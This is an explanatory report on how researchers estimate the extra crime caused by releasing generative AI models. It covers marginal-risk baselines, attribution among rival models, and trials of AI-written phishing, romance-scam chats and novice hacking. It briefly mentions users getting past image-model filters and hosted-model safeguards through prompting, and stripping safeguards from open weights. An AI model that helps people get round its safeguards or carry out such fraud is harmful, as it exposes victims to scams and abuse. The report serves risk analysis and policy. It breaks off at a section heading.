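# Estimating how much crime a released generative AI capability causes

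## Why release decisions turn on a comparison

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. People use it for ordinary work, and some use it to commit crimes. Criminal uplift is the extra crime, or extra harm from crime, that occurs because a company released such a capability to the public. To estimate it, researchers compare what happened after the release with what would have happened without it. The second scenario is called the counterfactual, and researchers have to estimate it because nobody can observe it.

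Stability AI put its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online for anyone to download in August 2022, and a typical dispute followed. Users easily got round its filters against sexual images, and pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people who had never agreed to it. A critic of the release can point to that sequence of events. A defender can reply that people had used Photoshop for the same purpose for years, and that a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, using cruder face-swapping software. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) records both sets of facts, and the two sides need not dispute either. They disagree about how many of the later images would have existed without the release, and counting the images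 cannot settle that.

The estimated harm of a release depends heavily on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. Stable Diffusion looks most harmful compared with a world without generative AI, and less harmful compared with the editing and face-swapping programs that abusers already had. Comparing it with the same model kept behind a company's website would give yet another answer. Policy documents usually use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond that of technology already available. Uplift is the difference between two amounts of crime, one of which somebody has to estimate, and marginal risk is the uplift expected before the release.

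### Hosted services, product features and open weights

A generative model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on many examples. Who can control the model later depends on who holds the weights.

In a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests to them. The developer can inspect the traffic, close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Monitoring is less dependable than withdrawing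 a model. Users sometimes get past a hosted model's safeguards through prompting, and a request to find the flaws in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

A company can also build a model into another product, such as a photo editor or a messaging app. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can watch how people use the feature and can remove it. The packaging also affects who misuses the model, because a simple interface lets people without technical skill use it, including offenders. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate about release has paid too little attention to how easily people can use what a developer releases. It cites apps built on image generators that people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without consent. Some of the victims were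 also minors. When such an app runs on downloaded weights, the model's original developer can't see how people use it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer does not see their requests, and they can modify it to disable its safeguards. Websites that distribute the weights can take them down, but copies already made stay in circulation. This happened to Meta in March 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA language models leaked soon after it offered them to researchers through an application form.

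Not everyone can run every open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model, cost $200,000 or more, though renting lowers the upfront cost. Many image generators, by contrast, run on a laptop or a phone. An open release therefore comes close to giving universal access to tools for making abusive pictures, but may not do so for the largest language models.

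These disputes are most often about fraud and phishing (messages that trick people out of money or passwords), hacking, sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and help with violence, from planning an attack to making a weapon. The baselines for these crimes differ enormously. Fraud was already very common long before generative AI, whereas photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the CSAM on the forums that Thiel and colleagues examined in 2023. A few thousand extra offences would be too few to notice in fraud totals but obvious in a category that hardly existed before.

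### How marginal risk became the standard of argument

Concern about releasing AI models predates Stable Diffusion. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language models in stages, smallest first, between February and November, mainly because it feared people would use them to mass-produce disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse in those months. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company's chief executive with concerns about how it had released the model. By then researchers had published warnings about open models and scams, hacking and biological weapons. Other researchers disputed these warnings, and the two sides often did not agree on what the models should be compared with.

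In a December 2023 policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model against closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, presents this as a key lesson of the brief and describes the longer paper that followed in February 2024 as putting it into practice. In one example from the longer paper, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the public internet. Researchers who leave the internet out of the comparison will find a grave risk where they might otherwise find hardly any.

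Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, the method by which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. Their procedure has six steps, and they worked through it for sexual imagery made without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who the offenders are and what resources they have. Here they are individuals and online groups who target public figures and people they know.
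2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Photoshop, face-swapping programs and the Telegram bot belong here.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as the charity-run scheme through which platforms take down known images.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. Open models can produce images of a chosen person, they demand far less skill than Photoshop, and several incidents had already done real harm.
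5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Keeping the models out of circulation is generally not feasible, because they run on ordinary devices, but platforms can act against versions tailored to this abuse and against the images themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards on future models would do nothing about the ones people have already downloaded.

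They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for this kind of abuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Conclusions like these go out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos, a hosted model, had hacking abilities far beyond those of any model available when the paper was written in February 2024.

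The paper also scores seven earlier studies on all six steps, using one study that discussed openness for each of seven kinds of misuse. Six of the seven fell short on at least one step. The scores for the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, matter most for estimating uplift.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Grounds for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails tailored to the victim | None | No analysis of whether open models defeat existing email defences |
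| Hacking with malicious software | None | No comparison with the internet or with closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Lower cost of writing shown, but not whether the content works or what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual imagery without consent | Partial | Growth of the trade linked to open models, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
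| CSAM | Full | Most computer-generated material traced to Stable Diffusion, with added burdens on police and moderators |

People have read too much into this table. It covers only seven papers, and the one on voice cloning dates from 2019, before most of the models in dispute existed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a missing comparison does not make a study wrong, and that it leaves the marginal risk unmeasured rather than showing it to be small. Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI. Even the full score for CSAM is generous if the aim is to measure uplift. Tracing the images to Stable Diffusion identifies the tool, and the small share of such images on the forums suggests a new kind of material, but neither shows how many offences would not have happened without the release.

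The framework also offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, as the paper presenting it states. A company therefore needs more than the framework to decide whether to go ahead.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and found general agreement among them that marginal risk was the right measure. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions: it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, it is greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and it comes from future models and adds to the risk from open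 models already in circulation.

This last condition is sensible for a government deciding what to restrict, since it cannot recall models that have already been released. But it also means that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the one before, and each could truthfully call its own contribution small. NTIA recognized part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

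The agency concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, and, in the accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024), not to restrict the systems then available. NTIA also identified a weakness in its advice. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a serious risk might arrive only after the release that created it. As a partial remedy, NTIA suggested watching the leading closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones within months or years.

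### American policy since then

The NTIA report predates current federal policy. President Trump rescinded the Biden order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, 2026). His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised support for open models (Semafor, *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns*, 2025).

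The announcement of Mythos changed the mood, and on 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government inspection up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, which returned to service on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The Foundation for American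 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same view from the other side of American politics.

The White House's vetting framework appears to exempt open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said that it would not apply to them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by US companies. The administration had still not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered among the things outsiders did not know.

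If those accounts are right, the government examines hosted models, which a company can quickly switch off, but not open models, which nobody can recall. One argument for this is that open models have lagged behind the best American hosted ones. But the June order sets a capability threshold and does not require a comparison with what hackers can already do using other tools. Fraud, sexual imagery and CSAM play no part in deciding which models qualify for inspection. The published rules omit the comparison that NTIA's commenters had broadly accepted in 2024. People still argue about releases in terms of that comparison, and about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has made it.

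### From capability to cause

Showing that a release caused crime takes several kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether the model can help a person commit the crime by giving some people the model and others only the older tools. Finding out whether offenders use it takes evidence about offenders themselves, who may distrust a new tool or have no need of it. Court records and developers' reports of abuse can show that an offender used a model in a given case, but the model may not have mattered, because the offender might have managed without it.

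Researchers use official statistics to check whether the total amount of crime changed, though these have gaps in what victims report and what police record. A model can be useful to offenders, and popular with them, without changing the total if they only use it in place of Photoshop. If the total did change, researchers still need to determine whether the release was the reason. That takes a credible estimate of how much crime there would have been without the release, based on the trend before the launch or, better, on comparable people or places that did not get the capability at the same time.

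## What exactly is being estimated

Statisticians would write the two amounts of crime behind an uplift estimate as potential outcomes, meaning the results that would follow from each choice open to a decision-maker. Let H(1) be the harm from crime in the year after a company releases a model, and H(0) the harm in that same year if the company had withheld it. Criminal uplift is the difference:

U = H(1) − H(0)

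After a release, police and banks can try to count H(1). H(0) is the counterfactual, so it has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in U.

The amount of harm depends on how often people try to commit the crime, how often they succeed, and how much each success costs the victim:

H = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

The loss from fraud is mostly money. The harm of CSAM or of sexual imagery made without consent can't be measured in dollars, so researchers need another measure, such as the number of victims.

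A release can change all three factors. A tool that writes fluent messages in any language lets a fraudster contact more people, and lets people who could not have committed fraud before take it up. The success rate rises if the messages are more convincing. The average loss rises if offenders use the tool to pick out richer victims or to keep a deception going longer. The factors can also move in opposite directions. Beginners who turn to fraud because it has become easy will probably fail more often than experienced fraudsters, so the average success rate may fall while total harm grows.

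Defenders can also use the model: banks to flag suspicious payments, and software companies to find flaws before attackers do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt such models and run them on their own machines. The paper comes from staff at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that capabilities useful for defence may also speed up attacks. The side that gains more will differ from crime to crime, and uplift can be negative, meaning that the release reduces that crime. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for this by considering whether an open release would "increase or decrease" a given risk.

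### One release, three numbers

An invented example shows how much the possible answers can differ. It covers one kind of fraud over one year, and each successful fraud costs the victim $1,000.

| Scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successful frauds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 10,000 | 2.0% | 200 | $200,000 |
| Rivals' models only | 14,000 | 2.3% | 322 | $322,000 |
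| Rivals' models and this release | 15,000 | 2.4% | 360 | $360,000 |

Suppose that the company did release its model, and that offenders used some AI tool in 60 per cent of the 360 successful frauds. Three figures could then turn up in an argument about the release:

- AI-involved loss is $216,000, which is 60 per cent of $360,000.
- Uplift over no AI is $160,000, which is $360,000 minus $200,000.
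- Uplift from this release is $38,000, which is $360,000 minus $322,000.

A bank deciding which scams its staff should learn to recognise wants the AI-involved loss. A government asking how generative AI as a whole has affected fraud wants the uplift over no AI. A company deciding whether to release this one model wants the uplift from this release, provided that its rivals' models will stay available.

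The AI-involved loss is larger than either uplift here because it includes frauds that would have happened anyway. Offenders committed 144 of the 360 frauds without AI. If those 144 would also have occurred in the world without AI, which had 200 frauds, then 56 of the AI-involved frauds replaced frauds that offenders would have committed with older tools. In other cases, uplift can exceed AI-involved loss, because some frauds that depend on AI would not be labeled as AI crime. For example, someone may use a model to steal passwords and sell them to a fraudster who never uses AI. The resulting fraud still counts toward the uplift.

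People easily confuse the three figures, since all of them are dollar amounts for the same year and the same crime. The AI-involved loss can also be counted, at least roughly, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of a fraud forum, cites the FBI's figures for complaints of AI-enabled fraud, among others, as signs of a fundamental change in how criminals organise. Complaints that mention AI cannot establish such a change on their own. In the invented example, a critic who holds the company responsible for $216,000 overstates the effect of its release nearly sixfold. A defender who quotes $38,000 to show that generative AI has done little harm understates the effect of the technology by a factor of four.

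Part of the $160,000 uplift over no AI cannot be assigned to either factor alone. The 5,000 extra attempts would have added $100,000 at the old success rate, and the higher success rate would have added $40,000 at the old number of attempts. The remaining $20,000 arises only because both rose. A controlled test that correctly found the rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent would therefore account for $40,000 of the uplift. The rest depends on how many more attempts people made, which a test of success rates does not measure.

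### When several models would each be enough

Uplift from this release is small in the example because most offenders who cannot get one model turn to another. In the extreme case, three companies release equally capable models, any one of which would be enough to raise losses from $200,000 to $360,000. Withdrawing one model would leave losses at $360,000, so each company can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, although the three releases together added $160,000. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

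Real offenders do not switch between models so freely. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists conditions that must hold before a company can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to misuse. Offenders must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist might pick a famous model over a more dangerous but obscure one. In that case, weaker safeguards on the famous model would add to the risk. In the fraud example, imperfect switching would explain why 1,000 attempts disappear when the company withholds its model, even though rivals still offer theirs.

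Several developers have nevertheless included comparisons with competitors in their safety policies, which deal with catastrophic risks rather than everyday fraud. Williams and colleagues found such comparisons, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. Meta's framework of February 2025 put a model in its critical category only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If either of two models would be enough to cause the catastrophe, neither meets that test. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. This provision may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting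 the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

One way to deal with overdetermination is to estimate the effect of the whole class of models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks such as ransomware and data theft. It compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The result is a kind of uplift over no AI, which covers the total effect of AI use but is little help in estimating what a single developer would achieve by withholding one model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baselines included existing AI models. It also warned that each release raises the baseline for the next, the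 same problem that arises under NTIA's definition of marginal risk.

Fixing the date of the baseline prevents this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does so for one threshold, on help with developing new chemical or biological weapons. It suggests asking what a team could do with only the best models of 2023.

Another approach treats a release as making a capability available sooner. Suppose that no comparable model existed, and that a rival would have released one six months later. If the $160,000 in losses is spread evenly over the year, the release accounts for six months of it, or $80,000. Researchers have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how many months to use. This method assigns most of the blame to the developer that releases first and very little to those that follow. The figure will be too low if the early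 start has lasting effects, for instance because people who took up fraud six months sooner stay in it.

The method also encourages self-serving forecasts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies may take into account the models they expect from competitors, each can justify behaving recklessly by predicting that the others will.

Shared attribution divides the effect of the whole class among the developers. It requires one more invented scenario, in which this model is the only one on the market and losses come to $340,000. Adding the model to a world without AI then costs victims $140,000, while adding it to a world that already has the rivals' models costs them $38,000. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each participant's contribution over every possible order of arrival. If the rivals count as one participant, it assigns $89,000 to this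 release and $71,000 to theirs, which add up to the full $160,000. The marginal effects, $38,000 for this release and $20,000 for the rivals, add up to only $58,000, leaving $102,000 attributed to neither.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. The brief suggests that AI developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to sexual images of one person.

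Under shared attribution, a developer cannot avoid its share of responsibility by pointing to its competitors. But the $89,000 reflects a judgement about responsibility, and withholding the model would have saved only $38,000. Both figures matter to a release decision, and a company should not present one as the other.

Anthropic's policy tries to address both marginal and absolute risk. The company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors do, and argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. Its board and an independent trust must approve the decision if that argument plays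 a major role. The company also promises to disclose when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The rules are voluntary and the company can rewrite them, but they would make it harder to pass off a small marginal effect as a small risk.

### Crimes that move, arrive late or differ in size

Substitution means that offenders use a different tool for the same crime. They may switch to another AI model, go back to Photoshop, or write their own scam messages. The easier it is to substitute, the less crime a company prevents by withholding a model, even if offenders would have used that model constantly.

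Displacement means that the crime itself moves to another place, platform, time or type of offence. After police took down RaidForums, a market for stolen data, in 2022, a successor called BreachForums soon emerged. Counting only the trade on RaidForums would have made it look as if the trade had ended. A new capability can also displace crime. If some of the 5,000 extra attempts in the fraud example came from people who gave up stealing cards to send AI-written messages, the fall in card theft offsets part of the rise in fraud, and the total uplift is smaller than $160,000.

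Displacement can also distort a comparison between two places. If ten crimes move from a town without the new tool to a town with it, the gap between the towns widens by twenty crimes, although the total has not changed. A researcher has to set the study's boundary wide enough to include crimes that move, and needs separate evidence to estimate how many do.

Some effects arrive late because offenders have to hear of a tool, learn it and fit it into what they already do. Sundriyal and colleagues searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, for mentions of AI. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's launch in the community devoted to attacking bank accounts, and 27 months after it in the one devoted to money laundering. A study that stopped a year after the launch would have missed both mentions.

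Open weights lengthen the period further, because nobody can recall the copies. Defences may also be slow to appear, so an estimate for the first year can be too high or too low. An uplift figure means little without a stated time period.

A count of crimes also leaves out how serious they are. In the example's world without AI, one more fraud, of $200,000, would double the losses but raise the number of successful frauds only from 200 to 201. If a few very large crimes account for most of the loss, a study can estimate the change in the number of crimes well and still be badly wrong about the change in harm. A percentage increase doesn't show how much harm was added either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

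### Catastrophes too rare to count

Counting doesn't work for the rarest crimes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated expected deaths instead in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written after Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction. He guessed that releasing the weights of models that could give such help with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. He explicitly compared this with a scenario in which nobody releases such a model with open weights and closed models have good safeguards.

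An expected 100,000 deaths does not mean that about 100,000 people die each year. Nearly all the harm comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Exactly 0.1 per cent of 30 million is 30,000, so the remainder has to come from a somewhat higher probability or from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people would both want to carry out such an attack and be at least slightly competent, and a commenter objected that terrorists rarely seem to try to maximise damage. (Greenblatt himself thought that the benefits of these models for research into preventing AI takeover probably outweighed the deaths, a judgement that rests on how large he takes that other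 risk to be.)

No record of past events could confirm or refute the figure. If a release adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the probability that it causes none in three years is 99.7 per cent. Three years without one are therefore almost as likely if the release is dangerous as if it is harmless. Ruling out an annual risk of 0.1 per cent by the usual statistical standard would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

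Researchers instead break the crime into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate each step without offenders using language models, based on historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimate how much using the models would add. This makes the assumptions visible, so critics can dispute the number of would-be attackers separately from the help a model gives them. The answer is still imprecise, because if the number of capable attackers could be ten times higher or lower, so could the expected harm.

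### When cheaper tools should raise crime

The numbers of attempts in the fraud example were invented. To predict real ones, economists start from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, which treats offending as a choice. In a simplified form, a person attempts a crime when

success rate × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of punishment × penalty

The cost of an attempt includes the offender's time and the risk of punishment as well as money. If fraudsters keep everything their victims lose, an attempt brings in $20 on average without AI and $24 with the release. Someone whose costs are $22 per attempt would therefore commit fraud only with the release. If the model also saves $3 of work per attempt, it draws in people whose costs were previously up to $27.

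How much crime rises depends on how many people are near that line. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in offending that follows a 1 per cent change in its cost or reward. Suppose that attempts rise by about 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the total cost of an attempt, and that AI halves the cost of writing a scam message. If writing makes up a tenth of the total cost, the total falls by 5 per cent and attempts rise by about 11 per cent. If writing makes up 60 per cent, the same halving cuts the total by 30 per cent and attempts roughly double. Tests of the model's abilities can't reveal the elasticity, which depends on potential offenders and the other costs they face.

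Many offenders act on impulse or misjudge their chances, which is the standard objection to Becker's model. The prediction still holds if enough people respond even roughly to incentives. A harder problem is that an offender may use the tool to send the same number of messages in less time. The tool then makes crime easier for people already committing it without adding much to the total.

Another step in the crime can limit the total. Fraudsters who have deceived a victim still have to move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it, often through accounts that other people open or lend to them. Suppose the accounts available in the example can handle only 220 payments a year. AI helps offenders deceive 360 people, but they can collect from only 220, and if banks stop or return the other payments, losses reach $220,000 instead of $360,000. Uplift over no AI drops from $160,000 to $20,000.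 Beyond that point, better messages do not increase losses, and fraudsters put most of their effort into competing for accounts.

Sundriyal and colleagues' findings on Dread loosely fit this picture. They divided fraud into six stages, from technical tools to laundering. Mentions of AI made up about 1 per cent of posts and comments in the hacking community, but only about 0.05 per cent (three mentions) in the community on attacking bank accounts and 0.04 per cent (five mentions) in the one on laundering. Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work. Far fewer people were active in both the bank account and laundering communities than chance would predict, so a fraudster with better tools for deception may still depend on specialists to get the money out.

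But the study counts words, and people can use a tool without discussing it on a forum. A launderer who handles the proceeds of AI-assisted fraud might also have no reason to mention AI.

Bottlenecks can ease over time. When accounts for moving money are scarce, their price rises, which attracts more suppliers, and offenders may use AI to forge the identity documents needed to open new ones. The uplift from a release can then grow years later, even if the model does not change.

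Other crimes have no such stage. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate has nothing to launder, and can do the harm by sending the picture to a few people. If making the material was the main obstacle to a crime, a tool that makes it easy removes that obstacle, and Becker's model predicts a much larger rise than it does for fraud.

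## Controlled tests of what a model adds

Researchers can test a model before anybody has used it to commit a crime. In an experiment, they give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, or send some people messages the model wrote and others messages from another source, and compare the results. In an evaluation, they ask the model for help with crimes and score its answers.

The two designs inform different parts of the formula in which harm equals attempts times success rate times average loss. An experiment mainly measures a change in the success rate. If the researchers also record how long the work took, they can help estimate how much effort an attempt takes and, through Becker's model, how many more people might try. An evaluation measures how much help a person could get by asking the model, but not how much more often that person would succeed. Neither design measures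 the average loss, because ethics boards would not let researchers cause participants real financial losses.

### Phishing emails

Much of the argument about AI and phishing goes back to one trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

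| Email | Fit to the recipient | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get through filters | Slight | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | Suited to students and researchers in general | 54% |
| Written by AI | Individual | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | Individual | 56% |

The uplift depends on what kind of email offenders would have sent without AI. The AI emails raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with ordinary spam, but did not raise it compared with the experts' email. AI would therefore make a beginner who would otherwise have copied old spam much more persuasive, but not a fraudster who already writes like an expert. The trial can't show how many real offenders belong to each type.

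AI and experts tied, but that result is also imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 28 percentage points either way, so either could be much better than the other.

Some of the advantage over spam may come from personal detail, whether a person or a model writes the email. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had a model write emails at four levels of detail and asked 180 American workers how they would respond. The least detailed emails mentioned only the recipient's workplace, and the most detailed mentioned a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 per cent, so the odds were about twice as high at the highest level as at the lowest. The workers knew that the emails were fake. AI wrote all of them, so the study measures the effect of detail but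 not of AI authorship.

A person can gather such detail too, but more slowly. When Heiding and colleagues did the research and writing by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents an email. A skilled fraudster would therefore mainly gain the ability to make more attempts. Even that gain depends on what the fraudster would have done otherwise, because the experts' single email did just as well with 25 people. The researchers doubt, though, that it would work on a larger and more varied group.

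*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) also found that participants rated AI-written emails above real phishing samples and thought them less suspicious. As in the 2024 trial, the AI messages were compared with what criminals commonly send, which is a reasonable baseline for the average offender but a poor one for the most skilled.

The figures from that trial now seem to circulate without their context. *SoK*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues of research on AI-written phishing, including work from 2026, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54 per cent in AI-enabled phishing "operations" and about 12 per cent in traditional campaigns. These numbers match the trial's and probably come from it, in which case the reactions of about fifty university volunteers are being cited as click rates for criminal campaigns.

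### A week of conversation

Romance scammers send weeks of friendly messages before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told volunteers that they would be texting with two people for a week, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the study, ten (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

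The human partners in this trial had only six hours of training. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice, so the 28-point gap probably overstates what AI would add to a professional operation. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, the trial skipped the early stage at which many real targets stop replying.

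An AI kept up a week-long friendship at least as well as a briefly trained person did, although installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. A gang that pays or forces people to do this work could use AI to run more conversations at once, and the gain would again be in the number of attempts.

### Novices attempting cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much chatbots help less skilled hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted attacks on practice systems. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked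 without AI.

On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences in completion, and those in speed, were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

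A small trial can fail to find a significant difference even if the model helped. Such trials have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a trial had 40 novices in each arm, and AI truly raised their completion rate from 20 to 38 per cent. The trial would find a significant difference less than half the time.

Effects of the size that matters for common crimes are even harder to detect. In the invented fraud example, AI raised the success rate from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, which means a fifth more fraud if the number of attempts stays the same. A trial would need about 21,000 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about trials of what AI adds to human performance, in fields from biosecurity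 to education. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants in total.

One way round the problem is to measure how many steps people complete, rather than only whether they finish. In Che, Poveda and colleagues' *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, some with code from mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. When the researchers combined the results task by task instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Such progress adds to harm only if some people complete the task, because a novice who gives up partway has not broken into anything.

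Weaker performers gained most in this study, consistent with the larger (though uncertain) gains for novices in the RAND trial. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and found that experienced teams gained a lot while less skilled ones did worse. The comparison was not randomised, so the teams with AI may have differed in other ways. The two randomised trials are better evidence about novices, but neither recruited anyone like the competition's best teams.

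Trials of this size can detect large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet got about 5 per cent of biology tasks right, and novices who also had language models got over 17 per cent right. The tasks were questions and coding problems, not laboratory work. The effect on hacking was different, so an uplift figure for one kind of misuse may not apply to another.

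### How the comparison arm distorts the result

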